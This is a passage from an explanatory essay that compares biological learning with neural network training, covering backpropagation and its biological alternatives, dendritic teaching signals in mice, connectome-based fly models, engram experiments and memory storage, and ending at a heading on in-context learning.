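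The size of a specification also doesn't show what it contains. A genome builds in some working abilities, and training code usually doesn't. Training code would be more like a genome if it included something like a g-network, which could give the model a useful structure before training. Copying an earlier model's weights also gives a head start, but as Zador points out, it avoids the bottleneck and therefore any pressure to keep only what is general.

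## Whether synapses change as network weights do

If the genome corresponds to training code, that leaves synapses as the counterpart of weights, but synapses and weights may not change in the same way. If synapses follow rules very unlike gradient descent, training and within-lifetime learning could both store information in connection strengths but change those strengths through processes that have little in common.

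Any process that learns by changing connections has to solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which connections to change. When a mouse misses a target or a model predicts the wrong word, changing the wrong connections may fail to correct the mistake or damage something that was working.

### How backpropagation assigns credit

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. The input is 1, and it reaches the hidden units through weights of 0.5 and 0.4, so their activations are 0.5 and 0.4. The hidden units feed the output through weights of 2 and −1, which gives an output of 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the target is 1, the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is negative because the output was too low.

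Nobody has told the hidden units what their activations should have been. Backpropagation works out an error for each of them from the error at the output:

$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\,v_j\,\delta_{\text{out}}$$

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the weight from hidden unit *j* to the output, and *f′*(*z*<sub>j</sub>) is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as its summed input rises. In this example, *f′* is 1 for both units. The first unit's error is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8, and the second's is −1 × (−0.4) = 0.4. The same output error therefore means that the first unit should have been more active and the second less. With several outputs, the formula adds up the contributions from all of them, and in a deeper network the calculation repeats backwards through the layers.

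Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the unit it feeds times the activation it carries, with the sign reversed. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, the input weights become 0.58 and 0.36, and the output weights become 2.02 and −0.984. The same input now produces an output of about 0.82.

### Why a literal copy in the brain is unlikely

The formula uses the forward weight, *v*<sub>j</sub>, to send the error backwards. A computer can look up this weight, but in a brain it corresponds to the strength of a synapse on a different neuron, and signals normally travel along an axon in one direction. A separate backward pathway would need synapses whose strengths matched the forward ones. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) discuss this as the weight transport problem in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*.

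Errors can also be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. And if feedback about an error excites a hidden neuron, that neuron may pass the excitation forward as though it were information about the world. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) lists several remedies that modellers have tried, including keeping the feedback weak, timing it differently, sending it through separate neurons, and cancelling the part that other inputs can predict.

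Backpropagation also has separate phases. The program runs the network forwards, stores the activations, and keeps them fixed while it calculates the errors. A brain keeps receiving input, so it has no obvious opportunity to hold its activity fixed in the same way.

These objections apply to a literal copy. A brain could still arrive at similar changes by another route, and researchers have proposed many.

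### Rules that use local activity and reward

The oldest candidate is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. A simple version is Δ*w* = *η* × (sending activity) × (receiving activity). The synapse needs no outside signal. But in the example network, this rule would strengthen the connection from the input to the second hidden unit regardless of the target, even though that connection should have become weaker.

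Spike-timing rules also depend on the order of events. In many laboratory preparations, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the input arrives shortly afterwards. The change therefore depends on whether the input might have caused the firing. It doesn't depend on whether the firing was useful, so neither kind of rule alone can train a deep network on an arbitrary task.

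That something could be reward. In a reward-gated rule, joint activity leaves a temporary trace *e* at the synapse, and a later signal *R* turns the trace into a lasting change:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,R\,e$$

*R* can be the same number everywhere in the brain. Such a rule can improve performance if neurons vary their activity at random, because it reinforces changes that tend to precede reward. But every neuron varies at once, so the effect of any one is hard to detect, and it gets harder as the network grows. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist whose laboratory studies the alternative, told MIT's news service in March 2026 that this kind of learning works but is inefficient, since all the synapses "basically get only one signal".

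Reinforcement learning in language models can also start from a single score for a whole answer, but backpropagation then turns that score into a separate change for each weight. The success of reinforcement learning in these models therefore isn't evidence that a broadcast reward alone would be enough.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is the usual candidate for *R*. In experiments in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue and responded little to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, firing fell below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

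Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern. Its error is the reward received plus the change in expected future reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The full equation usually discounts later rewards slightly. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the monkey has learned what the cue means. When the cue appears unexpectedly, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

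Not everyone accepts that dopamine carries this number, although the match is impressive. Some dopamine neurons respond to movement, novelty or unpleasant events, and dopamine levels can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Defenders of the idea can explain some of these findings by changing what they assume the animal predicts. Other researchers think dopamine regulates motivation or the speed of learning, or helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its cause.

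Even if the standard reading is right and dopamine signals that things went better than expected, this doesn't solve credit assignment within a large network, because the signal doesn't identify which of millions of neurons helped. The different dopamine signals in fruit flies allow somewhat more precision than a single signal would, but still far less than a separate error for every neuron.

### Sending an error to each neuron

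*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to avoid weight transport, called feedback alignment. It replaces *v*<sub>j</sub> in the backward calculation with a fixed random weight. If the two feedback weights in our example were 1 and −0.5, the hidden units would receive errors of −0.4 and 0.2, which are half the correct values but have the right signs. If the weights were 1 and 0.5, the second unit would at first receive an error with the wrong sign. During learning, however, the forward weights tend to come into rough agreement with the feedback weights, which makes the errors more useful.

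Each synapse then needs only its own input and an error for the neuron it feeds. The method can train networks with several layers, but it is less dependable than backpropagation. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (2026) reports that the method's results varied greatly with the starting weights on a small task in which one network had to imitate another. A rule that learned suitable feedback weights did better, and matched a version that copied the weights. It seems that a brain could solve the weight transport problem without copying weights, at least in small circuits.

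In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network's "energy" is, in the simplest case, half the sum of the squared prediction errors. To train the network, one holds the input and output at their correct values, lets the activity of the layers in between settle until the energy is as low as possible, and only then changes the weights.

In our example, the input and the output are both held at 1. The hidden activities move from 0.5 and 0.4 to about 0.63 and 0.33. With the old output weights, these new activities would give a predicted output of 0.93, much closer to the target than the original 0.6. The weights then change so that the same input will produce activities closer to these next time. The change at each synapse depends only on the activity of the sending neuron and the prediction error that remains at the receiving one.

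In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this order of events prospective configuration. The network first reaches the activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely. Earlier researchers had tried to suppress the shift in activity so that their models would behave more like backpropagation. Song and colleagues argue that the shift makes learning efficient.

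In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led the bear to expect the sound. Some of these also led it to expect the smell, so the next day it will expect less salmon too. In a predictive coding network, the hidden neurons shared by both expectations first settle to a lower activity. This would make the salmon prediction too weak, so the network corrects the new error by strengthening the connections to "salmon" in the same step.

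Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation in networks that make identical predictions when they have the same weights. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier. It also did better when the weights changed after each example, when training alternated between two sets of clothing categories, and when the meanings of some outputs were occasionally shuffled. Animals face these last three conditions more often than engineers do. Backpropagation normally averages over a batch of examples, which smooths out its erratic individual steps.

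The same study used the model to explain human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later they felt the "blue" force against a red background. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, as if the force had reminded them of the blue context. A small prospective network reproduced the effect, but one trained by backpropagation didn't. Bayesian models had already explained these data by assuming that people first infer which context they are in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people infer the context, but weaker evidence that the brain does so by this particular settling process.

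The largest image task in the study was CIFAR-10, which is much simpler than training a language model. Settling takes many steps for each example, so the method is slow on ordinary computers, although Song and colleagues cite a version that changes the weights during settling and runs about as fast as backpropagation. Standard predictive coding also needs matching forward and backward weights. These could come to match on their own if both weights of a connection always change by the same amount and gradually decay, because the initial difference between them would then fade.

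There is no sharp boundary between predictive coding and backpropagation. If predictive coding changes the weights after only the first few steps of settling, it can give the same update as backpropagation. A brain might move from one towards the other within a second of receiving feedback.

### A cortical circuit for backpropagation

Max and colleagues propose that the cortex uses separate neurons to signal errors and to represent the world. Their model puts the representation neurons in layer 5 and the error neurons in layers 2 and 3, where experimenters have found many cells that respond when what happens differs from what the animal expects. Errors travel between brain areas along their own pathway, and each representation neuron receives a correction from nearby error neurons. Both pathways run continuously, so the model has no separate phases.

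The researchers tested the model on networks of increasing depth, each trained to imitate a randomly generated network of the same shape. It did as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation at every depth they tried, up to five areas. Two rival models, in which the dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) calculate the errors themselves, did not scale well beyond two areas. But at five areas even the ordinary network couldn't fully learn the task, and training only its last three areas worked about as well, so the test is weak evidence about deeper networks.

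The model also leaves some of the original problem unsolved. Its error neurons can send negative values, which real neurons can't. Max and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons could handle positive and negative errors, but their model doesn't include them. To save computation, they also set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of using a learning rule they had tested elsewhere. Still, it is hard to claim that backpropagation is impossible in principle for a brain, although it is not known whether brains do anything like it.

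### How synapses change in living animals

One of the best-studied forms of rapid learning looks little like gradient descent. In the hippocampus, a place cell can abruptly start firing at a particular location. The 2023 review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how this happens. A long electrical event called a plateau potential occurs in the cell's outer dendrites, and synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it become stronger. One plateau can be enough, and the cells on either side of a synapse needn't fire together as Hebb's rule requires.

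The plateau triggers storage of what is happening at that moment. It depends on strong input, reduced inhibition and suitable neuromodulators, and it can occur when an animal explores somewhere new. This process resembles recording a single event more than gradient descent, which lowers a loss through many small steps. It suggests that no single learning rule covers the whole brain, though the cortex may still learn by gradual error correction.

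Even a single neuron can change its synapses by more than one rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone, and got water for doing so (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received the neurotransmitter glutamate, and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron.

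Synapses on the neurons' basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as in Hebb's rule. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. When the researchers prevented neurons from firing, the basal synapses largely stopped strengthening, but the apical ones continued to strengthen.

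This differs from a standard network, which applies the same rule to every weight, but the learning may still achieve the same thing. For example, if some neighbouring apical synapses carried feedback about success, activity alongside them could serve as a teaching signal. That is speculation, and the experiment covered only one type of neuron in one region. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, had found a related division in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, their neurons responded to it more strongly in the outermost apical branches, called the tuft, but not in the basal dendrites.

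### Looking for a teaching signal in the cortex

To recognise a teaching signal for a particular neuron, a researcher has to know whether that neuron should become more or less active. Normally nobody knows this. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved the problem by inventing a task in which they decided what each neuron did. (The figures here are from their preprint; the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.)

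The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in each of six mice and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse had 28 seconds to turn the pattern to the target and earn sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that normal fluctuations in activity would turn it far enough about half the time. Over 14 days the mice improved, mainly by reducing activity in the group that turned the pattern the wrong way.

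Feedback from other parts of the brain tends to reach a neuron's outer dendrites, so the researchers measured whether each signal in the dendrites was larger or smaller than they would expect from the activity near the cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the unhelpful one. When it was moving away, the relationship reversed. This opposition appeared in all six mice, whereas a broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike.

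These are the opposite signs that the two hidden units needed in our example. But the signals were faint. A classifier using the dendritic measurements could distinguish successful from unsuccessful trials with 63% accuracy just after the outcome and 57% just before it, where chance was 50%. The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not the size of the error, which standard backpropagation uses.

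In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the outer dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice learned poorly. This makes it more likely that the signals matter, but the inhibition also reduced the neurons' overall activity. Although the researchers adjusted the task to allow for this, the light could have disrupted learning in some other way. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they are part of moment-to-moment processing.

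The task also made credit assignment unusually easy, because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly and so were more like output units than hidden ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the cortex can pass an error through many layers, which is where backpropagation is most impressive.

*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, September 2026) makes the interpretation harder. The researchers trained 22 mice to lick a left or right spout depending on a tone, then moved both spouts to the right. A mouse that licked to the right as before now often hit the left spout by mistake, and such errors rose from 6% to 42% of the trials on which the tone called for a right lick.

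After 54% of these errors, the mouse immediately tried again towards the correct spout. Otherwise it gave up or licked the wrong way. Some tuft dendrites were strongly active when the mouse corrected itself, but the population showed little response when it didn't. A signal of error alone should have appeared in both cases, because the first lick had missed in both. The activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick made contact, which is too late to have started the correction but could be the right time to change synapses. Scheib and colleagues didn't test whether this activity causes learning. If it does, the cortex may learn more from an error followed by an attempt to fix it than from the error alone.

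### How close a match the lifetime view needs

The evidence doesn't support the claim that within-lifetime learning in brains uses the same algorithm as network training. Plateau potentials in the hippocampus can store something in one go, different parts of a neuron follow different learning rules, and the dendritic signals found so far don't match the errors in backpropagation.

A more modest claim is that synaptic changes approximate the gradient. For small changes, the effect on the loss is roughly

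$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i$$

If learning reduces the loss through small changes, this sum must be negative. The combined change must then point less than a right angle away from the direction of gradient descent. In that sense, any rule that reduces the loss by small steps follows the gradient to some extent, though the extent can be slight. In our example, a rule that changed only the first input weight, from 0.5 to 0.58, would raise the output from 0.6 to 0.76 while leaving the other three weights unchanged.

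So the useful question is how closely the brain approximates backpropagation. A fairly good approximation would need opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects, and the mouse experiments make it plausible that the cortex has them. The experiments don't show that the cortex can calculate these signals for neurons several steps away from the behaviour. Prospective configuration would succeed in a different way, because its departures from backpropagation let it learn better in some settings.

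The weakest claim is that experience changes synapses in ways that improve performance on some objective. Experiments support this when the researcher sets the task, as with the lever or the striped pattern. When no researcher sets the task, it is less clear what objective, if any, the cortex is improving on. The claim also doesn't favour the lifetime view, because natural selection improves fitness in a similar sense.

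Zador pointed out that gradient descent and synaptic plasticity change connections directly, whereas selection can't. This favours the lifetime view, and Byrnes's table depends only on this difference. But someone who uses the comparison to predict how much data a brain-like system would need, or how much it would forget when it learned something new, is also assuming that the learning rules are similar, and they may differ most in these respects.

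## What a connectome records and what a weight file records

Most neuroscientists expect the results of learning to remain in the brain's wiring, whatever rules change the synapses. If they are right, a good enough map of the wiring might record what the brain has learned, as a weight file does for a language model.

A weight file and the code that runs it determine the probability that the model gives to every possible next token after any input, so nothing else about the model is left to measure. Outputs can still vary because computers may round the numbers slightly differently and the program usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities.

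A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. To make one, researchers usually cut a brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, call such maps foundational but argue that wiring alone does not fully explain how a brain works.

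| Needed to calculate activity | Weight file and code | Typical connectome |
|---|---|---|
| **Which units connect** | Yes | Yes |
| **Whether a connection excites or inhibits** | Yes, from the sign of the weight | Sometimes, by inferring the neurotransmitter |
| **Strength of each connection** | Yes | Only a rough guide, from the number or size of synapses |
| **How a unit responds to its inputs** | Yes, in the code | No |
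| **Signals that bypass synapses** | There are none | No |
| **Current state** | Recomputed from the input | No |

Neurons differ in how easily they fire and how quickly they return to rest, partly because they have different ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out. Neuromodulators can change how a whole circuit behaves without any change visible under an electron microscope. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) adds gap junctions, through which current flows directly between cells, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

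They also warn that synapse counts don't translate directly into functional weights. The size of a synapse gives some indication of its strength. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections between neurons in mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were stronger.

### The worm

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Jain and Lichtman describe the project as part of an ambitious plan to relate genes, nervous system and behaviour. The plan led to important discoveries, but researchers still lack an account that unites the three, even for an animal with about 300 neurons.

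In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how well a worm's wiring predicts the spread of signals between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from those predicted by models based on the wiring. One reason was neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between cells not connected by a synapse. Some of these signals took effect in under a second, so not all of them are slow background influences. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

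### Models built on the fly's wiring

The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain*. Models based on fly wiring have predicted a surprising amount, though all of them fill in missing values.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the brain that detects visual motion. They combined earlier maps of small regions into one local pattern and repeated it across the eye, which gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* was

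$$w_{ij} = s_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,n_{ij}$$

Here *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses in the wiring map, and *a* and *b* are the types of the two neurons. The sign *s*<sub>ab</sub> came from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. Nobody had measured *α*<sub>ab</sub>, the strength of a single synapse, so the researchers fitted one value for each connected pair of types. They also fitted a resting voltage and a response speed for each type. In all, they fitted 734 numbers, or one for about every 2,000 connections.

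The researchers found these numbers by using gradient descent to train the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They assumed that the real circuit also estimates motion. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. The ten models' typical prediction of whether a cell responds more to light or to dark was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

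The wiring and signs contributed a great deal by themselves, because networks with random values for the unknown numbers still predicted light and dark preferences well, though they predicted direction preferences poorly. Training helped, but it didn't always lead to the same solution. In one group of trained networks, a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in another group it preferred downward motion. Their average errors on the task were almost equal, at 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the other.

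This is rather like having a language model's architecture and a rough guide to the relative sizes of its weights, then retraining it on a guess at the original objective to recover the rest. The guess was good here because biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades. Nobody could guess as confidently for much of the mammalian cortex.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, describes a model of the fly's whole central brain that needed no training. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The researchers took synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters from the connectome, but assumed the same electrical properties for every neuron and chose a single value for the effect of one synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it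 correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons would set off feeding movements, and the researchers confirmed this by using light to activate neurons in living flies.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections of six cell types to argue that they detect the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later bore out his prediction for the three types called Dm3. For circuits near the senses or muscles, wiring can therefore be enough to infer roughly what a neuron does, though predicting its exact activity is harder.

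### When the wiring is enough

Suppose a neuron makes ten synapses onto itself, and its activity at each step is its activity at the previous step times the total strength of those synapses. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, the total is 0.5, and a burst of activity falls to about 3% of its original level in five steps. If each has a strength of 0.1, the total is 1, and the burst persists indefinitely. A connectome would show ten synapses in both cases, but only the second circuit could hold a memory.

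In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring was often not enough to determine the network's behavior. According to a 2024 summary of their work on the seminar site World Wide, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can indicate which neurons would be most useful to record.

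Sparse wiring also helps, because each absent connection is one fewer unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. Using only the information about which units were connected, they retrained a copy of each network on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but fell to 0.38 when they had 80%. When the researchers also used noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely wired, but the test also assumed that the researchers knew the task exactly.

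In 2025 the MICrONS project combined recordings from about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with a wiring map of the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contained over 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons have both kinds of data. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect, even after the researchers accounted for how close the neurons' branches ran to each other. Still, the mapped volume is far less than 1% of a mouse brain, and many of its neurons receive input from outside it.

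### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

The largest connectome so far, published in September 2026, covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Even with AI, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Researchers can use the map to trace routes from the senses to the neurons that control muscles, which they couldn't do with a map of the brain alone.

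That gap was a problem for a demonstration in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. Its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him as saying that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons "because the body was not scanned". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the company had joined existing models of the brain and body, and asks whether the simulation showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a fly turns.

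Lifelike movement alone would be poor evidence that a model has the right brain, because deep learning may be able to make the wrong one work too. Two weeks later, another team used a network based on the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to control a simulated fly's body, as reported in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

### Finding and reactivating memories

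No one has shown that any of these models contains anything an individual fly had learned. Whether a better map would contain such memories depends on whether synapses store them.

In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled neurons in the hippocampus that were active while mice learned to fear a box where they received shocks. The labelled cells produced a protein that makes neurons fire in response to light. When the researchers shone light on these cells in a different, harmless box, the mice froze in fear. The next year, the team labelled cells that were active in a safe box and reactivated them while the mice received shocks elsewhere. The mice then froze in the safe box, although they had never been shocked there.

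Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram, and often call labelled cells like these engram cells. But the experiments show only that activity in the cells is enough to trigger the memory. Forcing a unit in an artificial network to become active might also produce a familiar output, even though the information needed to produce it was in the weights.

Other experiments altered the synapses themselves. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues used light to activate certain inputs to the amygdala in rats, and taught the rats to fear this activation. A pattern of light that weakens synapses removed the fear, and one that strengthens them brought it back. The following year, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues labelled dendritic spines in the motor cortex that had grown while mice learned to balance on a turning rod. Spines are small bumps on dendrites where most of the cortex's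 excitatory synapses are found. Shrinking the labelled spines disrupted the new skill, but shrinking spines in the same region that had grown during a different task did not. This is strong evidence that particular synaptic changes support particular memories, at least simple ones.

In a 2015 experiment, Tomás Ryan and colleagues trained mice and just afterwards gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The next day the mice didn't freeze when they returned to the box, and their engram cells lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow learning. Yet the mice froze when the researchers activated those cells with light. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the memory lay in which engram cells were connected, while stronger synapses were needed to retrieve it by ordinary means. If they are right, synaptic strength is less important for storage than many people assumed, but the memory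 would still be stored in the connections between cells.

### Memories that outlast their synapses

Unlike the weights in a stored file, synapses form and disappear over time. In 2015 Alessio Attardo and colleagues estimated that dendritic spines in one part of the mouse hippocampus last only one to two weeks on average. Many in the cortex last for months or longer, as one would expect if consolidation transfers memories there. In 2009 Guang Yang and colleagues found that when mice learned a movement, a small fraction of the new spines in the motor cortex survived for months. A few lasting spines might be enough to preserve a skill. The brain could also repair a memory by reactivating it, so that new synapses replace the lost ones.

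Even the neurons that represent something can change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed thousands of hippocampal neurons for weeks as mice explored a familiar place. Only about 15–25% of the cells active as place cells on one day were active again on another. Those that returned kept their preferred locations, and there were enough of them to work out where the mouse was. Drift was greater in a 2021 study of smell by Carl Schoonover and colleagues. A decoder trained to identify smells from the mouse's neural activity performed close to chance about a month later, although regular exposure to a smell slowed the drift.

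Some apparent drift may come from changes in attention, movement or the recording itself. Studies of well-practised movements have found much more stable activity. Even when the activity of individual neurons changes, the population can keep a stable overall pattern, or the neurons that receive its signals can adjust to the change.

A frozen language model has no such drift, since the same input gives the same activations apart from rounding. Continued training could produce drift, because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every output unchanged, but a recording from either position would show a different response. Drift is therefore compatible with storage in synapses, but a map made today might be a poor guide to which neurons take part in the same memory next month.

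### Could memories be stored inside cells?

A minority of researchers think neurons store memories in molecules inside the cell. In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory gave sea slugs electric shocks, then injected their RNA, a molecule that cells copy from DNA, into slugs that had not been shocked. When touched, these slugs contracted defensively for about 40 seconds, while slugs given RNA from unshocked animals contracted for only a few seconds.

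The main reply is that the shocks had made the slugs more reactive in general. An injection of RNA could do the same by making sensory neurons more excitable, without carrying a record of a particular event. To transfer the memory that one smell predicts food and another doesn't, the RNA would somehow have to affect the right connections in a different animal.

A 2014 study of ferrets by Fredrik Johansson and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They repeatedly stimulated the inputs to a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the second signal was due, even though its inputs carried no changing pattern to mark the time, and even after the researchers blocked local inhibition. Something within the cell apparently stored the delay. However, the mechanism could be at the cell's synapses,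 and the finding concerns delays of a fraction of a second, not facts or events.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel gives a more general reason for looking inside cells. He argues that animals remember quantities such as distances and durations, and that connection strengths are a poor way to store numbers that the brain must later retrieve and calculate with. Language models weaken this argument because they can recall dates and distances even though their weights are their only lasting store. But they don't show that brains store numbers the same way.

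If each neuron stored some memory internally, synapses would not correspond simply to weights, and even a perfect wiring map would miss that memory. The experiments that removed memories by altering synapses make it unlikely that all learning is stored this way, but both kinds of storage could exist.

### Changing values and changing connections

Pre-training usually changes the values of weights within a fixed architecture. Two connected layers typically have a weight for every pair of units, so training can make any of these connections important by moving its weight away from zero. A brain can't do this for every pair of neurons, because a synapse can form only where an axon passes close to a dendrite.

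Brains add and remove connections, especially early in life. Peter Huttenlocher found in 1979 that the density of synapses in the human frontal cortex peaks at the age of one or two, at about 50% above the adult average. Engineers sometimes delete weights from artificial networks too, but usually after training, to save computation.

Choosing which connections to make can itself store information. Armen Stepanyants and colleagues estimated in 2002 that cortical neurons form synapses at somewhere between a tenth and a third of the places where they could. If the fraction is *f* and every choice is independent, the capacity per existing synapse is

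$$\frac{-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)}{f}$$

For *f* = 0.2, this is about 3.6 bits. The strength of a synapse might add a similar amount. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from synapse sizes in the rat hippocampus that synapses have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Both figures are upper limits on capacity, but they suggest that a map without strengths could still contain much of what an animal has learned.

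Comparing connections before and after learning is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Subtracting the weights before training from the weights afterwards gives the exact change in each one. Mapping a brain with electron microscopy destroys it, so nobody can map the same animal twice. Other microscopes can follow synapses in a living brain, but only a tiny sample of them. Researchers therefore have to compare trained animals with untrained ones, whose wiring differs for many reasons besides training.

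Researchers can also combine a single map with what they already know about plasticity. The Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* describes a connectome of the circuit that the elephantnose fish uses to cancel interference from its own electric pulses. The circuit always pairs fast-learning cells, which are more vulnerable to random noise, with slow-learning cells, which provide stability. The wiring helped explain how the fish learns, but the researchers didn't use it to determine what a particular fish had learned.

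### What it would take to read a memory

A fruit fly learns to avoid a smell that comes before a shock, largely by weakening synapses in a learning centre called the mushroom body. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain carry information about smells, and any one smell activates perhaps 5–10% of them. Their inputs are partly random, so a researcher couldn't use a map of another fly to look up which cells respond to a given smell. The researcher would have to trace the connections inwards from the smell receptors and calculate which Kenyon cells respond.

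The researcher would next have to find which of those cells' output synapses were unusually weak. That might not work, because a synapse can weaken without visibly changing size, and some synapses are weak for reasons unrelated to learning. The researcher would need to know the normal range in untrained flies and what each output neuron does to behaviour. A convincing test would be to predict, from the maps alone, which smell each of several flies had learned to avoid.

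A person's memory of a name would be far harder to read, since nobody could trace it from the senses in a few steps. Even with every weight available, finding where a language model stores a fact isn't easy, and the usual way to learn which facts it has stored is to run it and ask it questions. Doing the same with a mapped brain would require a working emulation, which would need the cell properties and chemical signals that a connectome leaves out.

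## Whether learning from context resembles long-term learning or working memory

A model can use information from its context without any change to its weights. After reading four sentences about "dax", for example, it can use the word. Some people compare this to working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while a person dials it. Others compare it to learning, because the model can now do something it couldn't do before. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the second comparison, with its outer and inner loops, to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

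### How attention uses the context

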